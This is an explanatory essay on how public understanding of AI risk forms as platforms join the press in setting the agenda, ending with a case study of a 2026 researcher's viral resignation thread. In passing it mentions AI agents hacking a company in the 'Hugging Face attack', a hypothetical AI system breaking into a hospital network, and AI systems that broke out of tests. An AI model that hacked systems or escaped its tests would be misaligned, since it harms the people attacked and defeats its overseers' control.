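# How public understanding of AI risk forms when platforms rather than the press set the agenda

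## What does it mean to set the public agenda on AI risk?

Public understanding of AI risk is what people outside the field believe about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause, and how important they think those harms are compared with other public problems. AI risk covers any harm that people expect from AI, from errors, fraud and job loss to catastrophe. Few people can check claims about these harms themselves, so most depend on some medium to tell them. For most of the twentieth century that medium was the press, meaning newspapers, broadcasters and news agencies, whose editors decide what to publish. People now also hear about AI on platforms, which are services such as X, YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Substack that distribute other people's posts, usually in an order that software chooses. A warning may come from a creator, someone who publishes regularly to their own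 following outside a newsroom, or from a politician's or company leader's own channel, which is an account, newsletter or video feed with no editor in between.

Researchers who study how public attention forms often start from agenda-setting theory, which holds that the attention a medium gives an issue makes its audience think the issue is important. An agenda in this sense is a ranking of issues and implies no hidden purpose. In this field, salience means how important or present an issue is in someone's mind.

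### The Chapel Hill study

Agenda-setting theory dates from the 1968 US presidential campaign. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, two professors at the University of North Carolina, wanted to test the journalist Walter Lippmann's 1922 idea that the press supplies many of the "pictures in our heads" of a world we mostly cannot see for ourselves. As Weiss recounts in *Agenda-Setting Theory* (2009), they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill who had not yet committed to a candidate. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying.

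Five issues stood out in voters' answers, according to Guo, Vu and McCombs in *An Expanded Perspective on Agenda-Setting Effects* (2012). McCombs and Shaw measured the public agenda by ranking these issues by the number of voters who named each one. Foreign policy came first and law and order second. To measure the media agenda, they ranked the issues again by the space, time and prominence each received in the political news that Chapel Hill voters saw, which came from four local newspapers, The New York Times, Time, Newsweek, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. The two rankings matched almost perfectly.

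Researchers often express such a match as a rank correlation, which is +1 when two lists run in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one list reverses the other. The usual formula is 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where n is the number of issues and D is the sum of the squared differences between each issue's two ranks. With five issues, swapping two neighbours makes D equal to 2 and lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The near-perfect correlation from Chapel Hill compares the order of only a handful of issues in one town. Later studies found lower correlations, and Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, with an average of +0.53.

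A match between two lists also cannot show which one came first. Voters may have taken their priorities from the news, as McCombs and Shaw proposed. Editors may have covered what their audience already cared about, which they could judge from sales and ratings. Or events may have shaped both, as the Vietnam War plausibly did in 1968. McCombs conceded, with Valenzuela in *The Agenda-Setting Theory* (2007), that the study gave only limited evidence of causality.

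To find the direction of influence, a researcher has to change the news and see what happens to the audience. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) did this in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to a university office on six consecutive days. They filled in a questionnaire on the first and last days, and on the four days between they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news. The researchers had edited the tapes. In the first experiment, 13 people saw four added stories, eighteen minutes in all, about weaknesses in US defence, while 15 people saw none. Among those who saw the stories, defence rose from sixth to second in a ranking of eight national problems; in the other group its position did not change. A second experiment found similar effects for defence and pollution,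 but none for inflation, which participants had already rated at 18.5 out of 20.

The experiments show that news coverage can cause concern, which the Chapel Hill design could not establish. They are less informative about how much concern it causes in ordinary life, because the groups were tiny, the participants had nothing else to watch, and the last questionnaire came only a day after the last broadcast. Outside the laboratory, researchers compare coverage with later opinion, and opinion with later coverage. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review, reports nine such comparisons. Six favoured an influence from media to public, two favoured the opposite, and one favoured influence in both directions. Events that affected both coverage and opinion could still explain these results.

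The effect also varies from person to person. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs traces the variation to "need for orientation", which is high when a topic seems relevant to someone and they feel uncertain about it. The correlation between newspaper coverage and people's own priorities was +0.29 among those with a low need and +0.68 among those with a high need. Even heavy coverage has little effect when the audience judges a story irrelevant. Saturation coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, for example, did not lead Americans to judge his presidency by the scandal.

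### Issues and aspects of issues

The first level of agenda-setting concerns which issues get attention, and here AI competes with issues such as inflation and health care. The second level concerns which aspects of an issue get attention. Two people may both think AI is important, but one is thinking of students using it to write essays and the other of machines that escape human control.

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe a Texas case that involved both levels of agenda-setting. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of people in a state poll who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate fell. The communication researcher Salma Ghanem found that this concern correlated at +0.70 with the overall pattern of crime coverage in Texas newspapers, and at +0.78 with the frequency of stories that presented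 crime as a threat to the average person. The difference is too small to prove that the angle of the stories mattered more than their number. The falling crime rate is more informative, because it makes it hard to argue that events alone drove the concern.

Second-level agenda-setting is close to framing, which means shaping how people understand an issue by choosing which aspects to stress. In the political scientist Robert Entman's definition, a frame promotes a particular account of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. McCombs regards the two ideas as largely the same. Dietram Scheufele, another communication scholar, argued that they differ because repetition makes an issue easier to recall, whereas a frame changes how people interpret what they hear, even if the issue becomes no more salient. The distinction is useful for AI risk. A hundred short videos about deepfakes,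 which are AI-made imitations of real people, may make people think of AI more often, but even one comparison of AI with nuclear weapons suggests treaties and inspections as a remedy.

### Where the media's own agenda comes from

If the news sets priorities for the public, the next question is who or what sets them for the news. Three lines of research address that question, and each has a counterpart on platforms.

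The oldest of these ideas is the two-step flow. Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued in 1955 that mass media reach the public indirectly, through opinion leaders in people's own social groups. *Orígenes y desarrollo de la teoría de la agenda setting en Comunicación* (Ardèvol-Abreu, Gil de Zúñiga and McCombs, 2020) places the idea in a period when scholars thought media effects were weak. A creator who reads an AI company's safety report and explains it to followers resembles such a leader. But Katz and Lazarsfeld had in mind people who belonged to the same circles as those they influenced, whereas a creator may have a million followers who have never met them. A creator can also start a story that the press has not yet covered.

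Intermedia agenda-setting is the influence of one medium's choice of topics on another's. The sociologist Warren Breed observed in 1955 that small American dailies followed elite newspapers in choosing what to cover. *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting*, by Winter, Eyal and Rogers, compares this to a small-town editor hiring big-city editors to help make up the front page. *A network perspective on intermedia agenda-setting* (2020) explains that researchers now look for the same influence between the press and social media, in either direction. For example, a newspaper might report on a viral post, or a YouTuber might react to a newspaper article.

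Everett Rogers and James Dearing preferred the term "agenda building" for the wider process in which the media, the public and policymakers shape one another's priorities. McCombs and Valenzuela count public officials and public relations staff among the main outside influences on the news, since they supply reporters with press releases, briefings, staged events and ready-made video. Interest groups do the same when, for example, an AI safety charity briefs journalists or an AI company stages a product launch. On a platform, these groups can also reach the public without going through journalists.

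### When software and creators do an editor's work

A newspaper editor picks the stories, decides which go on the front page and answers for the mistakes. On platforms, creators decide what to post without needing anyone's approval, and ranking software decides who sees it, largely by predicting what each person will watch or respond to. Some of the responses come from bots, which are automated accounts. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) summarises research on presidential elections that found the agenda shifting partly away from the news media and towards the topics of ordinary users and bots.

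Ardèvol-Abreu and colleagues recall that in 1968 the priorities of Chapel Hill voters matched the news as a whole better than they matched news about the party or candidate each voter preferred. This surprised McCombs and Shaw, who had expected people to screen out the other side. But their voters drew on much the same nine sources. The finding looks less secure when people get news through personalised feeds. Two neighbours may see almost none of the same stories, which makes a single public agenda on AI risk harder to find.

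Platforms and the press also reward content differently, though less so than critics of platforms sometimes suggest, since newspapers and broadcasters have always needed an audience. The new element is that earnings can depend on the audience for each item. YouTube (2026) ties creators' earnings to viewers who click to watch or who stay past the opening seconds. A creator therefore earns no more for a careful account of an AI risk than for an overblown one that holds the same audience for the same time. Repetition may then make the overblown version seem more plausible than it should, a process scholars call an availability cascade.

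A newspaper can print a correction when it makes an error, and its editor is answerable if it does not. On X, users do much of this work by writing notes on other people's posts and rating one another's notes. In an example from Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), a user attached a note to a post about how X counts views, calling some of the post's information misleading and quoting X's help page. Another user rated the note helpful. The note quoted the best source, but it depended on a volunteer noticing the post, and a note on X does not appear when someone repeats the claim on TikTok.

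### Four kinds of AI risk claim

"AI risk" is too broad to be one item on an agenda. Claims about it fall into four kinds, which differ in how far people can check them against their own experience.

| Kind of claim | Typical content | What people can check for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | AI already produces errors, scams, fake images or unfair decisions | Often a good deal, since there are victims and faulty outputs to look at |
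| Economic disruption | AI will remove jobs or push down wages | Their own workplace, but not the wider economy |
| Catastrophe | AI will help cause mass deaths or the failure of essential systems, for example through a cyberattack or an engineered disease | Very little |
| Extinction | AI will bring about the end of humanity | Nothing directly |

Present harms and catastrophic risks overlap. If an AI system breaks into a company's network, that is a present harm, but a commentator may also cite it as a sign of catastrophe to come. The distinction still matters, because agenda-setting seems to work better on some issues than on others. Harold Zucker found in 1978 that coverage affected concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy, which people seldom experienced directly, but not concern about unemployment, crime or the cost of living. If the same pattern holds for AI, the media should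 influence fear of extinction more than fear of losing a job. However, the Texas crime figures don't fit this pattern, and need for orientation suggests the opposite for AI, because a person who finds extinction far-fetched will see no reason to follow the subject.

Counting all kinds of AI risk together can also hide changes in each one. Winter and colleagues compared front-page stories in the Toronto Star with four Canadian opinion polls on inflation, unemployment and national unity. They found no significant link between coverage and concern when they combined the three issues, but they did find a link for each issue separately, at different delays. Four polls are very little evidence, but the same problem could affect any single count of AI risk posts. For example, the total could double because of scam videos while discussion of catastrophe shrank.

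### What a view counts

Counts of that sort usually rest on views, and a view does not necessarily mean that a new person read the post. Under X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post adds a view, whether or not they follow the author. Someone who sees the same post on a computer and later on a phone adds two views, and authors add views by looking at their own posts.

YouTube has loosened its definition of a view in two steps. On 31 March 2025, it began counting a view each time a Short, its short video format, starts or replays, with no minimum watching time. Previously, a person had to watch for a few seconds (Tubefilter, 2025). On 24 August 2026, YouTube extended the same rule to long videos, podcasts and live streams. Resting the cursor on a thumbnail until the preview starts now adds a view. Creators can still see the stricter measure, called "engaged views", in their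 own statistics, but the public cannot. Matt Southern, in Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live*, expected public totals to rise as a result.

TikTok explains its public counter less fully. For advertisers, it counts a play when the video starts and does not count replays, according to help pages quoted in Winnin's *what is considered a view for each platform*. This is the nearest thing to a definition, but the public counter may or may not follow the same rule.

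Suppose a video warning about AI has a million views on YouTube. If each person played it 1.25 times on average, and four in ten stayed past the first few seconds, then 800,000 people started the video and 320,000 kept watching. Both rates are invented for illustration, and outsiders seldom know the true ones. Newspaper circulation has a similar weakness, because a sold copy does not prove that anyone read a particular article. But views and circulation overstate audiences by different and mostly unknown amounts, so comparing them does not show whether the video or the newspaper reached more people. Even two YouTube totals are hard to compare if one dates from before August 2026 and the other from after.

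## Do platforms now lead the press, or follow it?

View counts and circulation figures do not show whether a platform or a newspaper reached more people, so researchers also ask people where they get their news. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, does this every year. For its 2026 edition, it surveyed 97,520 people online, about 2,000 in each of 48 countries and territories. According to its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 54% of them used social media or video networks for news, 52% used television, and 51% used news organisations' own websites and apps. This was the first time platforms had come first in the average for all 48.

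They did so mainly because the other sources declined. Press Gazette (2026), a British trade publication for journalists, also gives the 2021 figures. The 2025 figures are derived from the yearly changes that the two publishers reported.

| Source of news | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and video networks | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Television | 64% | 54% | 52% |
| News organisations' own websites and apps | 63% | 53% | 51% |

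Platforms ranked first in 2026, but with a smaller share than in 2021, when they ranked last. The Reuters Institute calls this "a drift rather than a shift". It also suspects that Facebook explains part of the latest rise. Its owner, Meta, said in 2025 that it would put more news on the service, and Facebook's use for news then grew, especially among people aged 45 and over.

Platforms are ahead of news websites in 30 of the 48 markets. Of the other 18, 14 are in Europe and the rest are Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. In the United States, platforms had already taken the lead a year earlier, with 54% against 50% for television and 48% for news sites and apps, according to the BBC's *Social media now main source of news in US, research suggests*. Suriname Times (2025), citing the same survey, reported that the US figure for platforms was 27% in 2013.

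Age makes the largest difference. Worldwide, 52% of people aged 18 to 24 say social media, video networks or AI chatbots are their main way of getting news, 32 points ahead of any other source. Television is still the main source for people aged 45 and over. When the Reuters Institute asked Americans in March 2026 about the best way to follow the war in Iran, those under 35 were more than twice as likely as older people to choose platforms, and those over 35 were twice as likely as younger people to choose television. Among those under 35, the share not following the war at all was the same as the share relying mainly on news websites.

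### What an online survey can measure

The gaps between the three sources are small, and the survey method slightly favours platforms. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that an online survey somewhat overstates online habits and understates offline ones, particularly in countries where fewer people have internet access. A two-point bias would erase platforms' lead over television. Their lead over news websites is more reliable, because people need the internet for both. The 54% is not an estimate for the world's population. The average gives each market the same weight, so Denmark counts as much as India, and the samples from India and African countries contain too many young, urban English speakers.

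Respondents also have to remember what they did and decide whether it was news. Two American figures for the same year show the difficulty. The Reuters Institute puts the use of TikTok for news in the United States at 10%. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports 20%, from an August survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The institute asks about the past week, while Pew asks TikTok users whether they "regularly" get news there. Pew has asked the same question for long enough to show a trend. Regular use for news rose from 3% of adults in 2020 to 20% in 2025 and then stopped rising, and among adults under 30 it fell from 43% to 39%.

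For agenda-setting, the more serious limit is that the question concerns how news reaches people. A person who watches a BBC report on YouTube counts as a user of a video network, although BBC editors chose the story. The institute cannot say how much of the video people watch on platforms comes from established news organisations. Its 54% figure shows that software and creators now stand between much of the audience and the press, but not that software and creators choose the subjects.

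Trust figures are no easier to interpret. Only 37% of respondents in the 48 markets trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the question was first asked in 2015. In the United States the share is 25%, down five points in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026). Across the 48 markets, 22% trust the news they see on social media. But Pew's *Americans’ trust in local and national news organizations increases* (Reed, 2026) found that 62% of US adults have at least some trust in information from national news organisations, up from 56% in 2025. *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) found that trust in social media barely changed.

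The two results can both be right. "Some" trust is a lower bar than trusting most news most of the time, and "news" in the Reuters Institute's question includes whatever people see in their feeds. As people get more of their news from sources they trust less, their trust in news overall will fall even if they trust their newspaper as much as before. Agenda-setting also may not depend much on trust, since someone can distrust a video about AI and jobs and still come away thinking that the subject matters.

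### How many people rely on creators

Creators reach many people, but few depend on them. In the 2026 survey, 27% of respondents had seen content in the past week from creators who focus on news. The figure rises to 46% with creators who mostly do something else and sometimes talk about current affairs, such as the YouTuber Penguinz0, who began with video games. Someone uninterested in politics may first hear about an AI risk from a gaming channel.

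Of the people who use news creators, 47% say these creators meet most or all of their news needs. They make up 13% of all respondents, and 3% say creators meet all of their needs. In the United States, the shares are 15% and 3%, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026). People who follow creators also use more traditional news brands than the average respondent does, so creators mostly supplement the press, at least for now. Americans who get news only from creators are more likely than others to place themselves on the far left or the far right.

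The Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025) reports similar figures for the United States. Pew defines "news influencers" for respondents as individuals with a large following who often post about news or political or social issues. It found that 21% of adults regularly get news from them, the same as a year earlier, and 38% of those under 30 do. Of this audience, 69% mostly just come across the posts, so ranking software has a large part in determining what they hear about.

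### Testing who moves first

Surveys of habits cannot settle whether a subject starts on platforms and moves to the press or the other way round. For that, researchers use lead-lag analysis, which compares the timing of attention in two places. They count, say, the newspaper articles and the posts about an issue on each day. They then ask whether yesterday's posts help to predict today's articles, once they have allowed for yesterday's articles. In its simplest form the calculation is

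N(today) = a + b × N(yesterday) + c × P(yesterday)

where N is the number of articles, P is the number of posts, and a, b and c are numbers that the researchers estimate from the data. Suppose that a is 2, b is 0.5 and c is 0.01, and that yesterday brought 20 articles and 1,000 posts. The prediction for today is 2 + 10 + 10, or 22 articles, and ten of them depend on the posts. (The numbers are invented.) If c is reliably above zero, posts lead articles. The researchers then swap the two and test whether articles lead posts. Both can be true at once. Studies usually use several past days and more than two groups, in a model that statisticians call a vector autoregression.

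Posts that appear before news articles did not necessarily influence them. Suppose an AI company admits one morning that one of its systems has broken into a hospital's network. Users post about it within minutes, and newspapers print it the next day. The posts would come first even if no reporter had looked at a platform, because the company's statement caused both. Daily counts can also miss exchanges between platforms and the press that happen within hours.

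Pablo Barberá and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads? Who Follows?*, applied the method to Twitter (now X). They used software to sort posts from 2013 and 2014 by members of the US Congress and the public into topics, then compared the two groups. Legislators were more likely to follow the public's discussion than to lead it, even after the researchers accounted for media coverage, but they responded more to their own supporters than to the general public. This is evidence that attention on a platform can come before attention from politicians. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, and the people who posted about politics on Twitter in 2013 were not typical voters.

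*Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* (Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, 2022) compared the issues covered by the Swiss press with those in social media posts by Swiss parties and by individual politicians. The three influenced one another, but overall none led the others more than it followed. Switzerland has a small, multilingual press and many parties, so the balance may be different in the United States. The study also did not test whether creators with millions of followers influence newspapers more than politicians and parties do.

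### An experiment with the timing of stories

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment that tested the press's influence on a platform. King (2018) explained in a lecture on the work that such experiments are rare because editors will not usually let researchers decide what they publish, and because outlets compete for readers and so tend to cover what readers already want. Earlier researchers had looked for natural experiments, comparing homes that could receive a new television station with homes behind a hill that could not, or towns that got Fox News early with towns that got it late.

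King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to take part in an experiment that ran from 2014 to 2016. Groups of these outlets wrote and published articles on subjects the researchers had approved, on dates the researchers assigned at random. Because the dates were random, other news events should have been no more common in weeks with the articles than in weeks without them, so a difference in discussion between those weeks probably came from the articles.

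The articles added 13,166 Twitter posts about the broad policy area over the week, equal to about 62.7% of a normal day's volume. A normal day therefore had about 21,000 posts, so the increase was about 9% of a normal week's volume. That is still a large effect for a handful of mostly small outlets, and it was similar across different groups of the population.

The experiment shows that the press can start a conversation on a platform, even without famous newspapers. It does not rule out that platforms have the same power over the press, because it did not randomise posts. It also measured how much people posted, not what they came to believe. The link between articles and posts may have weakened since 2016. DiResta and Kleinfeld (2025) note in *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies* that X and other platforms now often limit links to news outlets.

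### Who supplies the stories

The press may still originate much of what platforms circulate. The Reuters Institute finds that most creators comment on or explain the news, and seldom break stories or investigate. Checking a leaked document or sitting through a court case takes time and money, and a newsroom can spread the cost over many readers. Only a few creators have a lawyer and a research budget. Established outlets also publish on platforms, and 36% of people who use social media for news say they always or often click through to the original source.

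Pew's *America's News Influencers* (Stocking, Wang and colleagues, 2024) seems to point the same way. The researchers sampled 500 people with at least 100,000 followers on one of five platforms and collected 104,786 of their posts from three separate weeks in the summer of 2024. An AI model sorted the posts by topic, and human coders checked about 1% of its work. Only 43% of the posts concerned current events or civic issues. The attempt to kill Donald Trump on 13 July took up 10% of these in the following week, against 5% across all three weeks. The Democratic convention took up 11% in the week it was held, against 4% overall. Creators were clearly reacting to events, but it is less clear whether they learned of them from reporters, since anyone could watch the convention live.

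The opposite case is that the press has lost control of which stories people notice, whoever wrote them. DiResta and Kleinfeld, who study online influence and democracy, argue that the old system, in which editors decided what deserved public attention, "has collapsed". They say that algorithms, accounts with many followers, creators with devoted communities, and audiences who respond and share now determine this together. Most Americans no longer seek out news. In a 2022 Pew survey, 38% said they followed it regularly, down from 51% in 2016, and the rest come across it among videos about parenting, sport or make-up. Paywalls keep many of them from newspapers, as only 17% of Americans had paid for news in the previous year.

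DiResta and Kleinfeld also compare the 400 million YouTube subscribers of the entertainer MrBeast with the 11.7 million subscribers of The New York Times. The comparison is weak, because subscribing to a YouTube channel is free, MrBeast's followers live all over the world, and his videos are mostly stunts. They concede that headlines from the established press appear in TikTok videos and that policymakers still read newspapers. But their argument does not require creators to do any reporting. The press publishes far more stories each day than anyone can follow, and if software and creators pick the few that spread, they can set the agenda with stories that newspapers wrote.

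Creators sometimes start a story themselves. In December 2025 Nick Shirley, a 24-year-old right-wing YouTuber, published a video alleging fraud at Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota. The Reuters Institute notes that the evidence was limited, but the video passed 100 million views, Vice President J. D. Vance promoted it, and federal investigations followed. The official reaction made it national news. Trump's posts can become news in a similar way without any creator.

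Outside the United States, some creators have taken over part of the press's role. In France, Hugo Travers, who publishes as HugoDécrypte, reaches 28% of people under 35, twice the share of the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper Le Figaro. In Turkey, where the government controls around 90% of the national media by one press-freedom group's estimate, former journalists work as creators because they can no longer report freely elsewhere. A reporter who loses a newspaper job and opens a YouTube channel is hard to classify as part of the press or of the platforms. The distinction is also unclear in the United States, where many of the best-known creators, such as Tucker Carlson, used to be television anchors, and where CBS made Bari Weiss its editor-in-chief after buying her online publication The Free Press.

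The press may also produce less original reporting in future. The Washington Post announced in 2026 that it would lay off a third of its newsroom, including the reporter who covered Amazon, which the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites also fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. These changes don't make creators better at reporting, and they could leave both creators and newspapers more dependent on what companies choose to announce.

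Current evidence suggests that platforms have more control over which stories reach younger people, while the press still does most of the reporting behind them. Neither of the two lead-lag studies found that newspapers simply dictate the subjects, but the experiment shows that they still have considerable influence. However, all these studies used data from before TikTok's rapid growth as a news source in the United States. A short video that reaches people who follow neither its maker nor the news may work differently from a Twitter post in 2014.

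### Does any of this apply to AI?

None of these three studies tracked AI as an issue. *Setting the AI Agenda* does concern AI, but it examines opinion articles in Swedish newspapers, so it cannot show whether platforms or the press moved first. Applying the three studies' findings to AI risk is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to expect AI to differ from the issues they covered.

Much AI news begins when a company releases a model or discloses that one has misbehaved. Reporters and creators receive the same document at almost the same moment, but creators can post about it before an editor has approved a headline. A study of whether platforms or the press lead would need hourly counts of posts and articles and a record of each announcement. Without these, researchers would mistake the creators' speed for influence. They would also have to count coverage of each kind of AI risk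 separately, because platforms might lead on one and newspapers on another. Victims of a voice-cloning scam can describe it in a video before any reporter has called them, whereas a claim about extinction usually starts with researchers or company leaders, who can give it to a newspaper, a podcast or their own followers.

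## How does a warning posted on a platform become news?

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning about AI appeared in a newspaper and on his X account, only minutes apart. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He had previously worked for its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At both companies he researched pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He explained his departure in a thread of seven posts. By 13 September the first had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026). Most of the posts and articles are timestamped, so their order is fairly clear.

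### What the thread claimed

Coxon began by accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and keeps making itself better. He predicted that such systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. Most reporters quoted a line from his third post, which said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private.

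He then turned to why these people keep building it. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake, and that people at Anthropic have, but want to get there first because they think nobody else will act responsibly. He argued that a private company should not take such a gamble, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The last post urged researchers at the AI companies to call for different conditions.

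Coxon claimed that people inside the companies believe AI could kill everyone, and that they are right. Their colleagues can confirm or deny the first claim. For the second, he cited recent progress and "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of AI agents hacked a company that hosts AI models. Nearly all the new evidence in the days that followed concerned the first claim.

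### The first two days

Coxon posted at 8:04 p.m. New York time, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy quoted the thread within 15 minutes. The Wall Street Journal had already published an exclusive article about his resignation, 18 minutes before the post according to sceptics whom paddo cites. The Journal's reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, confirmed on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that he had spoken to Coxon before the rest of the press did. paddo calls this a press embargo, in which a source gives a reporter the story early and the reporter holds it until an agreed time. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an analysis for public relations staff, calls it a "hybrid launch".

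So the warning was not purely a platform story. Minute-by-minute counts would show the newspaper leading, and daily counts would probably show a tie, but neither result would mean much because Coxon was the source for both the newspaper and the platform.

The Journal's article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, included details that the thread left out. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, and he thought its efforts were sincere. He had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Ramkumar also reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public and seeking a valuation of $2 trillion.

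That night, Anthropic employees replied on X. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Axios reported both replies in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

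The replies became part of the story before most Americans were awake. At 3:33 a.m. in New York, the technology site The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), which gave Hubinger's reply as much weight as the thread. Fortune published its first report, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), at 10:35 a.m. That afternoon Minnesota's public radio network posted an Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). Coxon had not answered the agency's messages, and neither company had commented yet, so the reporters worked from his posts and their own earlier coverage of AI systems that had broken out of tests. National public radio quoted the thread on air the same day, in a segment that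 the Oregon station KLCC (2026) carried.

The interviews that followed gave a somewhat different account. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned a stake in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. This is much milder than the third sentence of his thread, "Neither company is acting responsibly". He made the qualification in response to a reporter's questions, and anyone who read only his first post on X missed it.

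Reporters also pressed him on his experience. Coxon told Axios he had spent four months at Anthropic. The political scientist Ian Bremmer put it at six weeks in a reply on X, which *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces. paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. The thread gave only a total of three years at the two companies.

Some details changed as journalists and bloggers retold the story. The PBS presenter attributed the 10% estimate to Coxon, who had given no number. The Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, although X counts views, not people. paddo's summary of his own article changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which shortened the forecast by about six years.

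By the end of the week the story no longer depended on Coxon. Senators from both parties had reacted, and Anthropic had said in a statement, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

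### The view count, day by day

The published figures for the first post rise in order, with one exception. Two of the later ones come from Forlini (2026), a Fortune reporter, and from *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* by the newsletter writer Geudens (2026).

| When | Views of the first post | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, 8–9 September | nearly 76 million | ContentGrip |
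| 9 September, afternoon | more than 100 million | MPR News |
| 9 September, evening broadcast | more than 70 million | PBS News Hour |
| 9 September | more than 115 million | Axios |
| 10 September, 4:24 p.m. in New York | more than 150 million | Forlini |
| 12 September | 167 million | Geudens |
| 13 September | 169 million | paddo |
| 15 September | 169 million | Osterhout |

PBS probably used a figure from earlier in the day. The other figures suggest that the post got about 90% of its views in its first 44 hours and almost none after the fifth day. Interviews and articles kept appearing after views of the post had nearly stopped. Corrections got far fewer views. Bremmer's sceptical reply had 20,300 views when Osterhout copied it, about one for every 8,000 views of the original.

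### Earlier warnings

Researchers had been leaving AI companies with similar messages for more than three years. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) compares Coxon with several of them.

| Who and when | Where the warning appeared | Main message | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Interview with The New York Times | Human-level AI may be much closer than he had thought | No comparable figure |
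| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Posts on X | OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Letter on X | The "world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | The Wall Street Journal and X | AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives | 169 million in five days |

Hinton had the strongest credentials. He helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI and later won a Nobel Prize. He left Google to speak freely, and his warning reached the public through a newspaper that had decided he was worth hearing. Leike had led safety research at OpenAI, and Sharma had led a safeguards team at Anthropic. Coxon was half a century younger than Hinton and had no position in safety research, but drew by far the largest count.

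Sharma's letter did start on a platform, and the press picked it up within days, although its audience on X was less than a hundredth of Coxon's. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* treated it as the latest in a series of departures over safety. Reporters will cover a post that hasn't gone viral if its author held the right job. Nick Shirley's video about childcare centres, by contrast, had a huge audience before it became national news. The press got involved at a different point in each of the three cases.

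### Why this one spread

The wording of Coxon's post probably helped it become news. Leike's best-known line concerned one company's priorities, while Coxon described the death of everyone and gave a date, so Lichtenberg overstates the similarity in calling their posts "nearly identical". Sharma's letter covered AI, bioterrorism and a "whole series of interconnected crises", and Global News called it cryptic. Coxon's line is short, frightening and easy to read aloud on the radio. But thousands of people have posted frightening sentences about AI, so the wording can't fully explain the coverage.

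paddo puts most weight on the colleagues. When earlier researchers resigned, he argues, their companies stayed silent, whereas this time a senior scientist agreed and gave a number, which turned one man's allegation into a disclosure. Ramkumar made a similar point on PBS, saying that the others at Anthropic could easily have distanced themselves. The difficulty is the order of events. Hubinger replied to a thread that a national newspaper had just publicised and that was already spreading, so his reply may have been a result of its reach as well as a cause. Separating the two would take hourly view counts from that first night, set against the times of the replies.

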